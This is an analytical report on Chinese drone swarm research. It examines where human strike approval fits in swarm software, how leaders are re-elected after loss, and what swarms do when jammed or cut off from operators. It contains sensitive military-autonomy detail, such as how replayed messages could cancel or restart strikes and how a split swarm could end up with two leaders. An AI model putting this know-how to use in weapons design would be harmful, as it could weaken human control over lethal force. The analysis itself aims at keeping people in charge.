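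- In each aircraft, the commander module already blocks actions that don't fit the current mode. It could keep the aircraft out of an attack mode until it received a valid approval, even if the planning software had made a mistake.
- At the switch from circling to diving, the operator could approve one munition and one vehicle using the latest video. An attack by 21 munitions would then need 21 decisions.

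The system's task scheduler already distinguishes between blocking tasks, which must finish before the next task starts, and non-blocking tasks, which only have to start. A designer could put a "request approval" task between tracking and attacking. If it were a blocking task that ended only with a "yes", the drone would keep circling until someone approved. If it were non-blocking, the attack could begin as soon as the drone sent the request. The two versions would differ by one software setting, and a diagram of the five layers would look the same for both.

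Another way to organize these decisions is a behavior tree, in which software works through branches of conditions and actions. *Research on autonomous decision method of multi unmanned system*, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, uses a hierarchical tree for groups of unmanned machines and finds that it significantly reduces the number of commands people have to give. Giving fewer commands helps an overloaded operator but also leaves fewer chances to reconsider. Designers could preserve the chance to reconsider a strike by making human approval a condition on every branch that leads to an attack.

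Layering also helps explain why the engineering papers rarely mention approval. Liu and colleagues treat modules as black boxes with defined inputs and outputs, so an engineer can write the tracking planner without knowing what happens after tracking. A separate weapons team could add or omit an approval step without changing the published parts of the system.

Even a complete diagram wouldn't show who may give the approval. The university built its ground station in three forms: a vehicle, a portable set of screens for mountains and lakes, and a tablet. The tablet is for drone pilots or "high authorities" who want to monitor the swarm. The paper doesn't specify whether a senior officer could use the tablet to stop an attack that the crew in the vehicle had ordered.

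## What happens when the leader is lost

A swarm can lose its leader because an enemy shoots it down, its engine fails or jamming blocks its radio. The followers can't tell these causes apart at first, because in each case the leader's messages stop. They have to decide that the leader is gone, find a replacement and connect to it. If the swarm has lost a decision leader, it also needs a rule for whether the replacement may assign targets.

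### Detecting the loss

A leader normally shows that it is still working by sending a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. *Voting-Based Scheme for Leader Election in Lead-Follow UAV Swarm with Constrained Communication* (Zuo, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives each follower a countdown clock that restarts with every heartbeat. If the clock runs out, the follower treats the leader as lost. The researchers work at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, so among Chinese designs for replacing a lost leader, theirs has the closest ties to the armed forces.

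The length of the countdown is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting a real loss quickly. Suppose the leader sends one heartbeat a second and each follower misses one in ten at random. A follower that gives up after three misses in a row will wrongly declare the leader lost about every 18 minutes. In a swarm with 21 followers, that means a false alarm about once a minute. Waiting for five misses reduces the swarm's rate to about one every hour and a half, but an aircraft cruising at 19 meters per second flies 95 meters in those five seconds. Jamming makes the choice harder because it tends to block many heartbeats in a row.

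After a false alarm, the old leader is still flying and may still be sending commands. The fault may be in the follower's own receiver. The follower could check whether its neighbors still receive the leader's signal, but in Zuo and colleagues' design each follower acts on its own timer.

### Flying on without a leader

The simplest response is to let the remaining drones continue by consensus. In the earlier example, three drones in a line estimated how far along a road a vehicle had stopped, and drone 1, the leader, kept its estimate at 100. If drone 1 disappears after one round, drones 2 and 3 hold estimates of 130 and 152.5 and then adjust only to each other.

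| Rounds after the loss | Drone 2 | Drone 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 152.5 |
| 1 | 135.6 | 146.9 |
| 2 | 138.4 | 144.1 |
| 5 | 140.9 | 141.6 |
| Final value | 141.25 | 141.25 |

They settle at 141.25, a value that nobody ordered and no drone measured. Where they settle depends on when the leader disappeared. If drone 1 had lasted ten rounds, the others would have settled at about 117, or at about 102 if it had lasted thirty. Settling on the wrong shared heading might only send the formation slightly off course, but if the value were the aim point of a strike, 141.25 would be 41 meters from the leader's value.

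The drones can avoid this drift by switching to a virtual leader. If drone 2 stores the last value it received from drone 1 and keeps using it as the leader's value, both remaining drones still end at 100. A moving formation can extend the leader's last known path. *Resilient Formation Reconfiguration for Leader–Follower Multi-UAVs* (2023), for example, models the leader as flying straight at a constant speed, so the leader's last position and velocity would be enough to continue the path. But a real leader may have been about to turn, and the followers would need its planned route to predict the turn.

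A virtual leader can preserve existing orders but can't issue new ones. *LAEI* (2026), included only as a technical comparison, describes a design for drones supervised by a mothership that has the same limitation. If the drones stop receiving guidance, they continue their last valid assignment until the mothership regains contact. This is sensible for a drone searching a field, but if the assignment were a target, it would remain in force after the swarm had lost the node that could change it.

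Zhang, Xue and Gao (2019), of Northwestern Polytechnical University, combined a leader with consensus control in *Distributed adaptive fault-tolerance consensus control for multi-agent system*. They studied a triangular formation with one leader at the tip and three followers in a line behind it. When a fault in the leader interrupts the formation's communications, the followers compensate with information from their neighbors. The researchers proved that errors in the followers' distances from the leader settle at fixed values. Because the proof concerns distances to the leader, it seems to fit a faulty leader that is still flying better than one destroyed by an enemy.

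### Choosing the successor

An operator can name a successor before takeoff. *A Resilient and Energy-Efficient Smart Metering Infrastructure Utilizing a Self-Organizing UAV Swarm* (2025), a civilian design and so again only a comparison, uses this approach and distinguishes two kinds of handover. In a hard handover, the leader fails suddenly and the backup takes over at once, with only the information it has already received. In a soft handover, the leader predicts its own failure and transfers the role beforehand, which gives it time to pass on its information.

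Naming a backup in advance also leaves the choice of the next leader to a person. Zuo and colleagues object that a fixed choice can't account for what happens during the mission. For instance, the backup might be far from the task area while another drone is already inside it with full information about the targets. They therefore have the followers vote for the next leader.

Once its clock runs out, each follower becomes a candidate and calculates a score for itself. The general formula weighs position, velocity, remaining energy and factors related to the task. The experiments used only position:

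Q_i = 1 / ‖P_i − P_c‖

Here P_i is the position of drone i and P_c is the center of the swarm, which the old leader sent with its heartbeats. A drone 50 meters from the center scores 0.02, and one 200 meters away scores 0.005. A candidate that receives a vote request from a higher-scoring drone votes for that drone. Otherwise it requests votes from its neighbors. A candidate that collects more votes than a set threshold becomes the leader and starts sending heartbeats.

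The scheme adapts Raft, an algorithm that lets a group of computers keep identical records even if some crash. Under Raft, each computer votes for a leader once in a numbered round called a term. If no candidate wins a majority, the computers wait for random lengths of time and try again in a new term. Zuo and colleagues removed the terms and let a drone change its vote whenever a better candidate appears.

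The simulated swarms had 30 to 100 followers, with 100 runs for each setting. The leader was disabled at step 50 and had 10 steps to return, after which the swarm had 50 steps to elect a new one. With a radio range of 400 units and a threshold of half the swarm, the proposed method produced a leader in around 70 percent of runs, compared with less than 10 percent for the version based on Raft. This is a clear improvement, but it still left close to a third of the swarms without a leader. The method also completed elections with a radio range about 25 percent shorter, and the highest-scoring drone won most completed elections. The simulation left out delays and bandwidth limits, both of which jamming would make worse.

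The score determines what kind of leader the swarm gets. A drone near the center has good radio links but, like the cluster heads in the Shanghai design, isn't necessarily suited to targeting. Zuo and colleagues suggest adapting the formula to the mission, for example by favoring a drone that is close to the ground station and can forward instructions. Such a drone would probably be a better leader for an armed swarm, because it could request instructions from a person.

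*Resilient Formation Reconfiguration for Leader–Follower Multi-UAVs*, written partly by staff of the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering, uses a more elaborate score to choose a new leader. The score combines a follower's errors in position and velocity relative to its neighbors, its remaining energy and the value of its equipment, using rules based on expert knowledge. The researchers warn that promoting a drone at random could be disastrous, but their four measures concern how well a drone flies and what it carries, so a follower could score highest without having seen any targets.

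An enemy could also exploit an election. In Zuo and colleagues' scheme, each drone reports its own score, so a captured drone could claim a very high one and win. *SwarmRaft* (Dev, Madhwal and colleagues, 2025), a Russian design for correcting faulty position data, notes that Raft is meant for machines that crash, not ones that act maliciously. The leader in that system only checks and corrects positions, and the swarm elects a leader for each time step, so the swarm would lose little if one failed. An impostor would have much more power in a swarm whose leader assigns targets.

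### Reattaching the followers

Choosing a new leader doesn't by itself connect the other drones to it. *A Comprehensive Review of UAV Formation Control from a Mission-Driven Perspective* (2026), from the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, describes a centralized arrangement in which followers communicate only with the leader. If that leader were lost, the followers would have to open links to one another before they could vote on a replacement.

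The formation in *Resilient Formation Reconfiguration for Leader–Follower Multi-UAVs* has a similar weakness. Only followers 1 and 2 receive the leader's signals directly. The odd-numbered drones form a chain behind follower 1 and the even-numbered drones form one behind follower 2, which keeps the number of links low. Under these rules, only the leader connects the two chains, so losing it splits the formation until the drones make new links. The method promotes the successor and renumbers the drones while changing as few links as possible. In simulation, it kept up to 67 percent of the links after the leader left, compared with 100 percent after a follower left.

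A more flexible approach is to rebuild the leader-follower tree continuously during flight. Zou, Wang and colleagues presented such a method in *RSC* in June 2026. It is included here as a technical comparison, not as evidence of what the PLA is developing. Leaders in a crowded area often fall behind their followers and can't get past them, so the method lets a leader and a follower exchange places. They swap when each drone is closer to the other's intended position than the other drone is, by a set margin, and when every drone affected can still communicate. If A leads B and C, and B leads D, then after A and B swap, B leads A and C, and A leads D.

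In tests of this method, 25 simulated drones flew past three to six obstacles. The swarm got through without a collision and reassembled accurately in 83 percent of runs. Without leader swaps, the figure fell to 49.5 percent, mostly because drones got stuck. But the leader decides on and broadcasts each swap, so it can't arrange its own replacement after being shot down. To handle that case, the method would need a regular "heartbeat" signal from the leader and a way for a follower to start a swap.

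Other Chinese researchers focus on repairing the network. *A Fault-Tolerant Control Method for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Formation* (2020), also from the Air Force Engineering University, covers broken links and faults in an aircraft's control surfaces and actuators. *Distributed topology reconstruction of UAV formation network under communication fault* (Song, Qi and Jiang, 2025) describes how to rebuild a mesh network from within the formation. *Distributed Recursive Grouping-Based Fault Self-Healing of UAV Swarm With Individuals Failure* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes how to regroup the surviving drones after random losses, because one drone's failure can set off others across the swarm.

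*A Swift and Omnidirectional Formation Approach based on Hierarchical Reorganization* (2024) describes "authority redistribution" and a "power transition" between leaders, but the drone that takes over is only a motion leader.

### When the swarm splits

Replacing the leader is harder if the swarm loses communications at the same time. Suppose an enemy destroys the leader and jamming splits the remaining 21 drones into groups of 12 and 9. If a new leader needs a majority of the 21 votes, or at least 11, the group of 12 can elect one but the group of 9 can't. Those 9 drones stay leaderless, though they may still carry weapons and have their old assignments.

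Without such a rule, each group could elect a leader by a majority of the drones it can still reach. Seven votes would be enough in the larger group and five in the smaller. The swarm would then have two leaders, each with a copy of the target list. If a commander canceled a strike through one leader, that would not stop the other.

Zuo and colleagues tested two thresholds for winning an election, half the swarm's votes and a fixed 15 votes. If a swarm of 100 splits into groups of 60 and 40, both groups can elect a leader under the fixed threshold, but only the larger group can reach half. The fixed threshold made elections easier to complete in large swarms, partly by giving up the guarantee of a single leader. The researchers measured how often elections finished, how good the winner was and how long they took, but not how often two drones won.

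If drones can change their votes, two candidates can both win even with the half-swarm threshold. Suppose candidate A wins with 11 votes to candidate B's 10. If one of A's supporters switches to B before hearing the result, B also reaches 11. Raft prevents this by allowing each machine only one vote per term.

The old leader may also have survived the split. If it is flying with the nine, they still receive its heartbeats and do not hold an election, while the other 12 validly elect a replacement. Leaders in Zuo and colleagues' design have no fixed term and step down only after a fatal failure, so both would keep giving orders. To prevent this, a leader could stop giving orders whenever it no longer receives messages from more than half of its followers.

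A majority rule can leave every drone without a leader if the swarm's network splits. Harbin Institute of Technology's patent *A Distributed Center Selection and Communication Method for UAV Swarm* (2022) describes a way to choose a new central node when the old one disappears. Its test cases include six drones whose network breaks into two groups of three. If electing a center required a strict majority of the original six, or four drones, neither group could elect one. Under the same rule, an enemy who split 21 drones into three groups of seven would leave all three groups unable to elect a center.

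*Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026), a search-and-rescue design included here for comparison, allows several leaders at once. Each isolated group elects its own "executive" and keeps a local copy of the task board, the shared list of what needs doing. The drones store the board in a form that lets them merge the copies later without conflicts. In a rescue, the worst result of having two leaders is usually that two groups search the same valley, but in a strike, both groups could attack the same target before they merge their lists.

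In an armed swarm, every group could choose a motion leader to keep its drones together and prevent collisions, but only a group with a majority could have a decision leader. The nine drones in the example could then hold their formation or fly home without assigning new targets.

### What the successor inherits

The published designs pass on very different things.

| Design | Who takes over | What passes on |
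|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | The winner of the vote | The role of coordinating and instructing followers; each drone already has the swarm's center from the last heartbeats |
| *Resilient Formation Reconfiguration for Leader–Follower Multi-UAVs* | The follower with the best assessment | The leader's place in the formation and its links |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | A newly chosen center | The role of communications hub |
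| *A Resilient and Energy-Efficient Smart Metering Infrastructure Utilizing a Self-Organizing UAV Swarm* (comparison) | A backup named by the operator | Coordination, data collection and communication outside the swarm |
| *LAEI* (comparison) | No one | Each drone keeps its last valid assignment |
| *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (comparison) | An executive in each group | The group's copy of the task board |

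None of these designs includes a rule for authorizing strikes. The civilian ones don't need one. The omission matters more in Zuo and colleagues' paper, because they work for the PLA, refer to battlefields and define the leader as the drone that gives its subordinates "unambiguous instructions". They don't specify whether those instructions could include an order to attack, or how a new leader would learn which attacks a commander had approved.

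The path is the easiest for a new leader to take over, because the followers have already been tracking the old one. Tasks are harder, because a follower may have only its own. A target list is harder still, because an outdated copy can be dangerous. For example, a commander might cancel a strike on a truck, and the leader might crash after relaying the cancellation to only eight of its 21 followers. If the drone nearest the center becomes the new leader and is one of the other 13, it still has the truck on its list.

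The full version of Raft is designed for this problem. The computers in a Raft group treat a change to their records as final only when a majority has stored it, and they refuse to vote for a candidate whose records are older than their own. If the cancellation had reached 11 of the 21 followers, a candidate without it could get at most 10 votes and would lose. If only eight had it, a drone without it could still win, but the commander would not yet have received confirmation and would know that the cancellation was in doubt. Zuo and colleagues took only the election stage from Raft and replaced the comparison of records with their score, so the best-placed drone wins even if its information is out of date.

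Even if the list is complete and current, the successor still needs rules for what it may do with it. An approval for a specific drone to attack a specific target can remain valid after the leader changes, but it should identify the aircraft by a permanent ID, because in a design that renumbers the drones, another aircraft could become "drone 7".

A broader permission is harder to interpret. If a commander allowed the leader to choose among the radars in an area, the permission could apply to one particular aircraft, perhaps because of its sensors, or to whichever drone is leading. The other drones' votes can't settle this, since they never had the authority to choose targets and can't give it to the winner. At the middle level of the Chinese scale, where a person must intervene for kinetic strikes, the natural rule is that a successor may relay existing approvals but not issue new ones.

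The search-and-rescue design could help enforce such a rule because it labels each task as coming from the operator or the swarm, and gives the operator's tasks priority. A new leader in an armed swarm could use the same labels to continue with the commander's targets and hold back any that the drones had added. The successor would need to receive the labels along with the target list. Because the labels would show only where a target came from, a separate entry would be needed to record whether a person had also approved the strike.

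### Losing a crewed leader

If the lost leader is a crewed fighter, a drone can take over its position and task list but can't replace its crew's judgment. The candidates in Zuo and colleagues' election are all drones, as are the followers in the Rocket Force university's design, so using either method in a mixed formation would put a drone in charge. A swarm that had a human on the loop could therefore lose that supervision without anyone having decided to remove it.

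A fighter directing four drones might be shot down after its pilot has approved strikes by three of them but while the pilot is still examining the fourth target. The first three drones would still have valid approvals, but the person best placed to cancel them would be gone. The fourth would have an assignment but no approval. A fallback rule that keeps the last valid assignment, like the one in *LAEI*, would have to distinguish between these two situations, or the fourth drone might attack as well.

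The pilot may also be alive but silent, because crews sometimes stop transmitting so that an enemy can't locate them. A follower's countdown clock runs the same way then as it would after a crash. If the drones elect a successor after ten seconds, the pilot may resume transmitting and find them following another leader's orders. A message announcing the silence and its expected length would prevent that election, though it wouldn't help if the enemy shot the fighter down during the silence.

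Designers could limit succession to nodes with people. Zuo and colleagues already include aircraft type in the data describing each candidate, so a formula could exclude drones from the role of decision leader while still letting one guide the formation. Authority over strikes would then pass to another crewed aircraft or to the ground station, if the drones can still reach either. A pilot running low on fuel could make the same transfer as a soft handover, telling the next crew which strikes are approved, pending or canceled.

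## What happens when the ground link is lost

Drones that have lost a crewed leader can get orders from the ground station only while their radio link to it works. Jamming, terrain or distance may break the link, and sometimes mission rules deliberately limit transmissions. *Cooperative UAV search strategy based on DMPC-AACO algorithm in restricted communication scenarios*, written partly by members of a PLA Air Force unit, lists both such rules and interference as causes of restricted communication. The paper is about search missions, but strike missions would have the same communication gaps, so the drones' response has to be programmed before takeoff.

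There are four main responses, and they affect the commander's authority differently.

| Response | What the drones do | Authority to strike | Can a commander still cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return or loiter | Fly home or circle | Lapses, or pauses until contact resumes | No need, because the drones hold fire |
| Continue | Attack only targets approved earlier | Frozen as of the last message | No |
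| Relay | Exchange messages through another drone or a mothership | Stays with the commander, at a distance | Yes, if every relay works |
| Select and strike on board | Find and attack new targets | Passes to the machine, within its earlier orders | No |

A swarm could use several of these responses in turn. It might spend 30 seconds looking for a relay, circle until it has just enough battery to get home, and then return. The engineers who set those limits would also decide how long a commander's approval lasts.

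The layout of the network limits what a swarm can do when it loses the ground link. *Secure communication technologies for UAV swarm* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose lead author works at CETC's 29th Research Institute, describes a star network in which drones can communicate only through the ground station. If they lose the station, they also lose contact with one another. In a mesh network, the drones can still exchange messages, and any drone that can still reach the ground can relay messages to the rest.

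The survey also distinguishes a controlled mode, in which the ground station directs the drones and can do much of their computing, from a fully autonomous mode, in which the swarm makes decisions and carries out missions without a ground station or other outside intervention. A drone built only for the controlled mode may lack the computing power to choose targets itself. The survey mentions battlefields but does not discuss weapon release, so "carries out missions" could mean anything from mapping to attack.

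### Returning or circling

Many civilian drones fly home when they lose contact with their controller. If an armed swarm did the same, losing the link would end its authorization, and no drone would attack until a commander approved the strike again.

The farther a drone is from home, the less time it can wait for the link to recover. If one of the National University of Defense Technology's aircraft loses contact 20 kilometers from home with 30 minutes of its one-hour endurance left, it needs about 17 and a half minutes to fly back at cruising speed. That leaves roughly 12 minutes to circle, with no reserve for a headwind. A one-way munition may be unable to land, in which case its designers have to choose where it will crash.

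Circling also leaves it unclear whether the earlier approval to attack still applies. If the link returns after eight minutes, the software could resume the attack at once or ask for a new decision. Resuming at once would let a drone strike before the operator has seen any new video.

The university's aircraft circled a target, and an engineer on CETC's Atlas swarm described a ring of waiting drones as a reserve to replace lost ones, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. In neither case were the drones circling because they had lost the link. Chinese work on combat swarms, including the 2026 review of loitering munitions, mostly looks for ways to keep fighting when communications are poor.

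The military reason is that an enemy with a jammer could turn back any swarm that retreats when it loses contact, and no force planning a blockade or invasion would want to depend on such a weapon. DroneXL wrote that Russian jamming initially neutralized 90 percent of Ukrainian drones.

### Continuing with approved targets

A swarm that loses its ground link can finish what its commander has already ordered. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control's 2025 standard comes close to requiring this, since it requires disconnected machines to be able to carry out preset tasks.

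How much the commander has decided depends on how the approval describes the target. Suppose it covers a missile launcher at a crossroads. A drone that has only the coordinates will hit the crossroads even if the launcher has left. If the drone has a description, it will look for the launcher, and its software may have to determine whether a similar vehicle 500 meters away is the same one. The list of approved targets hasn't changed, but the drone now identifies the target and does part of the selection itself.

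The approval should also limit the number of attacks. If the first drone drops out of contact on its final approach, the others can't determine whether it hit anything. The swarm could then keep sending replacements, turning one approved strike into three.

Shi and Zhao proposed in *PLA Daily* that the authority of frontline units should widen automatically. They weren't writing about disconnected swarms, and their proposal would work badly for one. Losing the link could trigger the wider authority, but an order to narrow it again could not reach the swarm.

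### Relaying orders

A relay keeps a person involved when the swarm is beyond direct radio range. If a radio reaches 10 kilometers and the swarm is 40 kilometers from the base, three drones spaced along the route can connect the two over four links. If each link works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the route works about 81 percent of the time. A second, separate route would raise the chance that at least one works to about 97 percent. A strong jammer near the swarm could still block both, because both routes end there.

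Chinese manufacturers already have some of the equipment. EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026) lists communication relays among the payloads for the Atlas drones. *Interference management for UAV swarms* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) recommends relay networks and frequency hopping, in which a radio keeps changing channels, for multirotor drones whose links suffer interference. It lists inspection, mapping, logistics and security as typical jobs for those drones, so it offers little evidence about strikes.

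Relays may also carry traffic mainly in one direction. Chen Jinping and Xu Mingjing, two Taiwanese officers, cite Chinese articles from 2017 and 2019 on American swarms that pass intelligence back from drone to drone. That is enough for reconnaissance, but a commander who wants to stop a strike must also be able to get an order to the particular drone that is attacking.

Each relay gives an enemy another place to interfere. Dai and colleagues list replay attacks among the threats, in which an attacker records a genuine message and resends it later, without needing to decode it. If a commander cancels a strike at 10:00 and orders it again at 10:05, an enemy could stop it by resending the cancellation at 10:06. Resending an old approval could also restart a strike that the commander had called off. Numbering each order would let the drones discard repeats, provided that an attacker can't alter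 the numbers.

For severe jamming, Dai and colleagues suggest that the drones convey important messages to a ground receiver through the shape of their formation or the orientation of individual drones. With 16 recognizable shapes, each would carry four bits, enough to select a preset message such as "target found, awaiting approval." The method as described only sends information from the swarm to the ground, and the receiver must be able to see the drones. A commander would need another signal to reply, perhaps a light that the drones' cameras could detect.

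### What the January 2026 broadcast showed

Press coverage of the university's 200-drone test can give the impression that its swarm had reached the fourth response. State television reported the test on January 20, 2026. Researcher Xiang Xiaojia told the broadcaster that every drone carries an intelligent algorithm and that the drones form a swarm through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation", according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which draws on the *South China Morning Post*. He also said that his colleagues had tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference, and that affected drones could still plan their own flight paths and search an area together.

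The other statements in circulation came from different people:

| Statement | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Drones negotiate with one another | Xiang | Coordination, with no mention of approval |
| Drones plan paths and search under interference | Xiang | Flight and search |
| Each drone can switch between reconnaissance, distraction and strike | Press account of the broadcast | Roles within the swarm |
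| One person can control more than 200 drones | State television | The number of operators |
| Drones keep operating without contact from an operator | Tom's Hardware | A complete loss of contact, which Xiang's reported words don't mention |

The last line comes from the headline at Tom's Hardware, an American technology site, which described the drones as cooperating "even after losing communication with operator". The article, also available as 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm*, attributes this to the anti-jamming algorithm. The writer may have guessed correctly, but interference is different from a total loss of contact. If jamming cut a 100-kilobit-per-second channel to 1 percent of its capacity, live video would be impossible, but a 100-byte cancel order would still get through in 0.8 seconds.

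Replanning a route is also very different from choosing a target. A drone that avoids a jammed valley and searches the next one has performed, at most, the detection step. Xiang's reported remarks don't cover what it does after finding a radar there. With the same search algorithm, it could then circle, report the radar when the link returns, or attack it. Strike was one of the available roles presented in the footage, but the coverage doesn't report a strike during the interference test.

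According to DroneXL, "one operator" probably means a mission commander who sets objectives and monitors the screen while the algorithms handle flight and tasks. If so, the drones could keep flying almost normally after the link is lost, even though the only person able to stop them could no longer monitor or command them. Continued flight is therefore a poor sign of whether anyone is still in charge.

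### HG-STR, a simulation of choosing under jamming

A Chinese simulation published in May 2026 comes much closer to the fourth response. In *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) present the Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning (HG-STR) algorithm. The researchers work at Northwestern Polytechnical University and Xidian University, and a national laboratory for airborne sensing and data fusion provided part of their funding. They wanted drones to keep making joint decisions while the communication network breaks into changing fragments and targets appear and disappear.

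Each drone builds its own graph of the situation, with different types of node for the other drones, the moving targets and the areas still to search. A neural network called a graph Transformer works out how the nodes relate, and it treats a drone near a target differently from a drone near a search area.

A memory unit then covers the moments when the drone can't see. In its usual form, a gated recurrent unit updates its memory like this:

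h_t = (1 − z_t) · h_(t−1) + z_t · c_t

Here h_(t−1) is the old memory, c_t is the candidate new content and z_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes. The closer z_t is to 1, the more of the old memory is replaced by the new content. A drone that loses sight of a truck behind a building can therefore act on what it saw earlier instead of abandoning its plan. If a different truck comes out the other side, the same memory could make the drone more likely to mistake it for the first one.

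When messages do get through, another learned component determines which matter most. The last part uses a pointer network to choose from a list of objects. The network scores each object and converts the scores into probabilities. For instance, three targets with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would have probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Engineers do not have to rebuild the network when the list grows or shrinks. A linked output sets the amount of resources to commit, which in a strike might mean the number of munitions.

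The test scenario was a reconnaissance and strike mission across several areas. The researchers report three main results:

- HG-STR improved the task completion rate by 37.14 percent over traditional rule-based algorithms. If that is a relative gain, a rule-based swarm that completed 70 percent of its tasks would rise to 96 percent.
- Each decision took milliseconds, compared with seconds for methods that optimize the whole plan at once.
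- The swarm still achieved a 94 percent task success rate with an extremely short communication radius.

The abstract describes no human approval step. A "tactical" upper layer makes decisions, a lower layer executes commands, and the policy network assigns the objects. The simulation may have included an approval step anyway, since abstracts leave out a great deal. The obvious place for one is between the two layers, but it would be hard to use in the scenario the paper studies. When the communications network is fragmented, a request for approval may never reach a person, and the drones would have to wait.

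The speed gain also matters much less if someone has to approve each target. If human review takes ten seconds, cutting the computation from two seconds to ten milliseconds shortens the whole decision from 12 seconds to about 10. The full benefit comes only when the drones act without waiting for approval, or when a person has approved a whole class of decisions beforehand.

If task success measures only whether tasks were completed, it includes strikes that a commander would have canceled. An operator can at least read the bids in an auction and ask why drone A outbid drone B, but can't get a comparable explanation from the weights of a trained network.

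Most news reports led with a "100 percent kill rate", a figure that isn't in the abstract. SOFX's *China Unveils AI Drone Swarm Algorithm* (2026) attributes it to the researchers. It could be compatible with the 94 percent, which applies only to very poor communications. The phrase "find and kill them all", which SOFX used in its headline, came from an unnamed Beijing defense expert imagining a future order to a jammed swarm. The researchers' more modest stated plan is to run the algorithm on small onboard computers and test it in real flight. DroneXL (2026) calls the 100 percent figure noise and describes the aim of working without a radio link as the important part, which seems right.

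*Networked Dynamic Assignment and Conflict Resolution Method* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Beihang University and a Shanghai spaceflight-control institute, is another such work besides HG-STR. It assigns targets among networked interceptors that have delayed communications and a limited field of view. Each interceptor uses only information from within a limited number of network hops. The targets are maneuvering objects that the interceptors are already meant to stop, so the method decides which interceptor takes which target but not whether to engage.

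### CETC's claim of drones without human control

The strongest public claim comes from CETC, whose engineers said in a 2026 state media video that drones "still know how to complete the mission together" with "zero signal" and operate "without human controls". Hosford (2026) quotes them in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, written for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. Hosford finds the claim somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian companies have made similar ones. One small firm advertises a module for autonomous target recognition that fits on a 10-inch quadcopter.

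The advertisements are reasonable evidence that the components exist, but weaker evidence about a whole swarm, because the companies want customers and, as Hosford notes of the small firm, probably PLA contracts.

In FindTube's *Inside China's Drone Swarm*, an English machine transcript of what appears to be the same program, the quoted passage begins with "The goal is". The engineers first want the drones to understand one another's intentions without a signal, and hope they will "ultimately" work without human control. A machine transcript is a poor source for exact wording, but a goal and a result are different enough that the claim shouldn't count as a demonstrated capability.

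Drones can coordinate without signals in simple cases. Suppose three drones share a rule that drone 1 takes the westernmost target, drone 2 the next and drone 3 the easternmost. If all three see targets A, B and C, they divide them correctly. But if trees hide A from drone 2, it sees only B and C and takes the second, C. Drone 3 also attacks C, and no drone attacks B. Each drone can infer the others' choices only while they all see the same targets. Without signals, they also cannot receive an order to cancel the attack.

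The video did show an attack on one of three similar-looking targets at a test range. In the state broadcaster's English text, CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), engineer Zhang Wei says the swarm has "autonomously identified the command vehicle" and that "we will carry out an autonomous strike" next. According to Huanqiu, hitting the command vehicle was the assigned task, so the people running the test had chosen what to attack, and the swarm had to work out which of the three objects it was.

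Zhang's word "next" leaves room for the crew to make a decision before the strike. CCTV+ says the target was identified before the attacking drones launched, which would have given the crew time to approve or refuse the strike. EurAsian Times says the drones found the vehicle after launch, which would have left less time. Neither account mentions an approval or a severed link. An operator was at the controls throughout, so the demonstration fits a swarm that continues attacking an approved target at least as well as one that chooses its own.

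### Does approval before launch preserve control?

If a swarm may lose contact at any moment, its commander could make every important decision before takeoff. Armies already do this with other weapons, such as artillery. A gun crew can't recall a shell, but few people would say that the officer who ordered the shot had no control over it. On this view, a commander has the same kind of control over a drone that attacks an approved target after losing its link, even though the drone takes longer to arrive.

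Approving a strike in advance is riskier with a drone that searches for most of an hour than with a shell that lands in a minute, because there is more time for something to make the strike wrong, such as a bus stopping beside the target. If the chance of this were 1 percent each minute, the risk would be 1 percent over a one-minute flight, nearly 10 percent over ten minutes, and about a third over 40 minutes. These rates are invented, and the risk would be much lower for a radar on an empty hill than for a truck in a town.

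A shell also goes where the crew aimed it, but when an operator approves an attack on "any launcher in this valley", the software picks the vehicle. The artillery comparison therefore works well for a short flight to a fixed target at known coordinates, but poorly for a broad search.

Designers can narrow the gap by giving each strike approval an expiry time that the drone's own clock enforces. A ten-minute approval then ends on schedule even if the commander can't get a cancellation through. In a stricter version, the ground station must renew the approval every minute, so jamming stops new attacks within a minute. The drawback is that an enemy who knows the limit can stop new attacks by jamming the link until the approval expires.

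Onboard software could also abandon an attack if it detects people or a civilian vehicle near the target. Because this check can only stop a strike, a false alarm wastes a munition, and a missed detection leaves the danger no greater than it would be without the check. However, the check covers only changes that someone anticipated, and it may share the weaknesses of the recognition software that found the target.

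A source that mentions "approval before launch" doesn't establish much about human control unless it also gives the limits of that approval. On the Chinese scale, approving one vehicle as a target at one place for ten minutes could reasonably count as keeping a human on the loop, but approving every radar in a district until the drones' batteries run out would be hard to distinguish from leaving the human outside the loop.

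Losing the link also makes it harder to check afterward what happened. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that autonomous systems with little or no connection may leave few operator logs or video feeds, making it extremely difficult to establish whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible. The ground station would still have a record of what the commander approved, but the drone's images from its last seconds would usually be destroyed with it, unless it had sent them to another drone that returned.

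According to Small Wars Journal, the main problem is deciding where human control must stay, which is a policy matter rather than a technical one. For a disconnected swarm, the two are hard to separate, because a rule that a person must be able to cancel every strike requires the swarm to hold fire when it can no longer receive that person's commands.

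## What patents and public tests show is being built

CETC's engineers hope for drones that can finish a mission without a signal, and university papers describe swarms that assign targets by auction. Patents and public tests give some idea of how much of this China is building, but the two seem inconsistent at first. Most of the patents describe drones that coordinate among themselves, while the swarms the PLA can fly today probably still depend on a central node.

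### The 2023 patent survey

Stewart surveyed Chinese swarm patents for the China Aerospace Studies Institute in October 2023. The search returned 493 records, of which Stewart judged 371 relevant. Some irrelevant results are hard to avoid. A patent that mentions "particle swarm optimization", for example, may have nothing to do with drones, because the term refers to a general method for solving mathematical problems.

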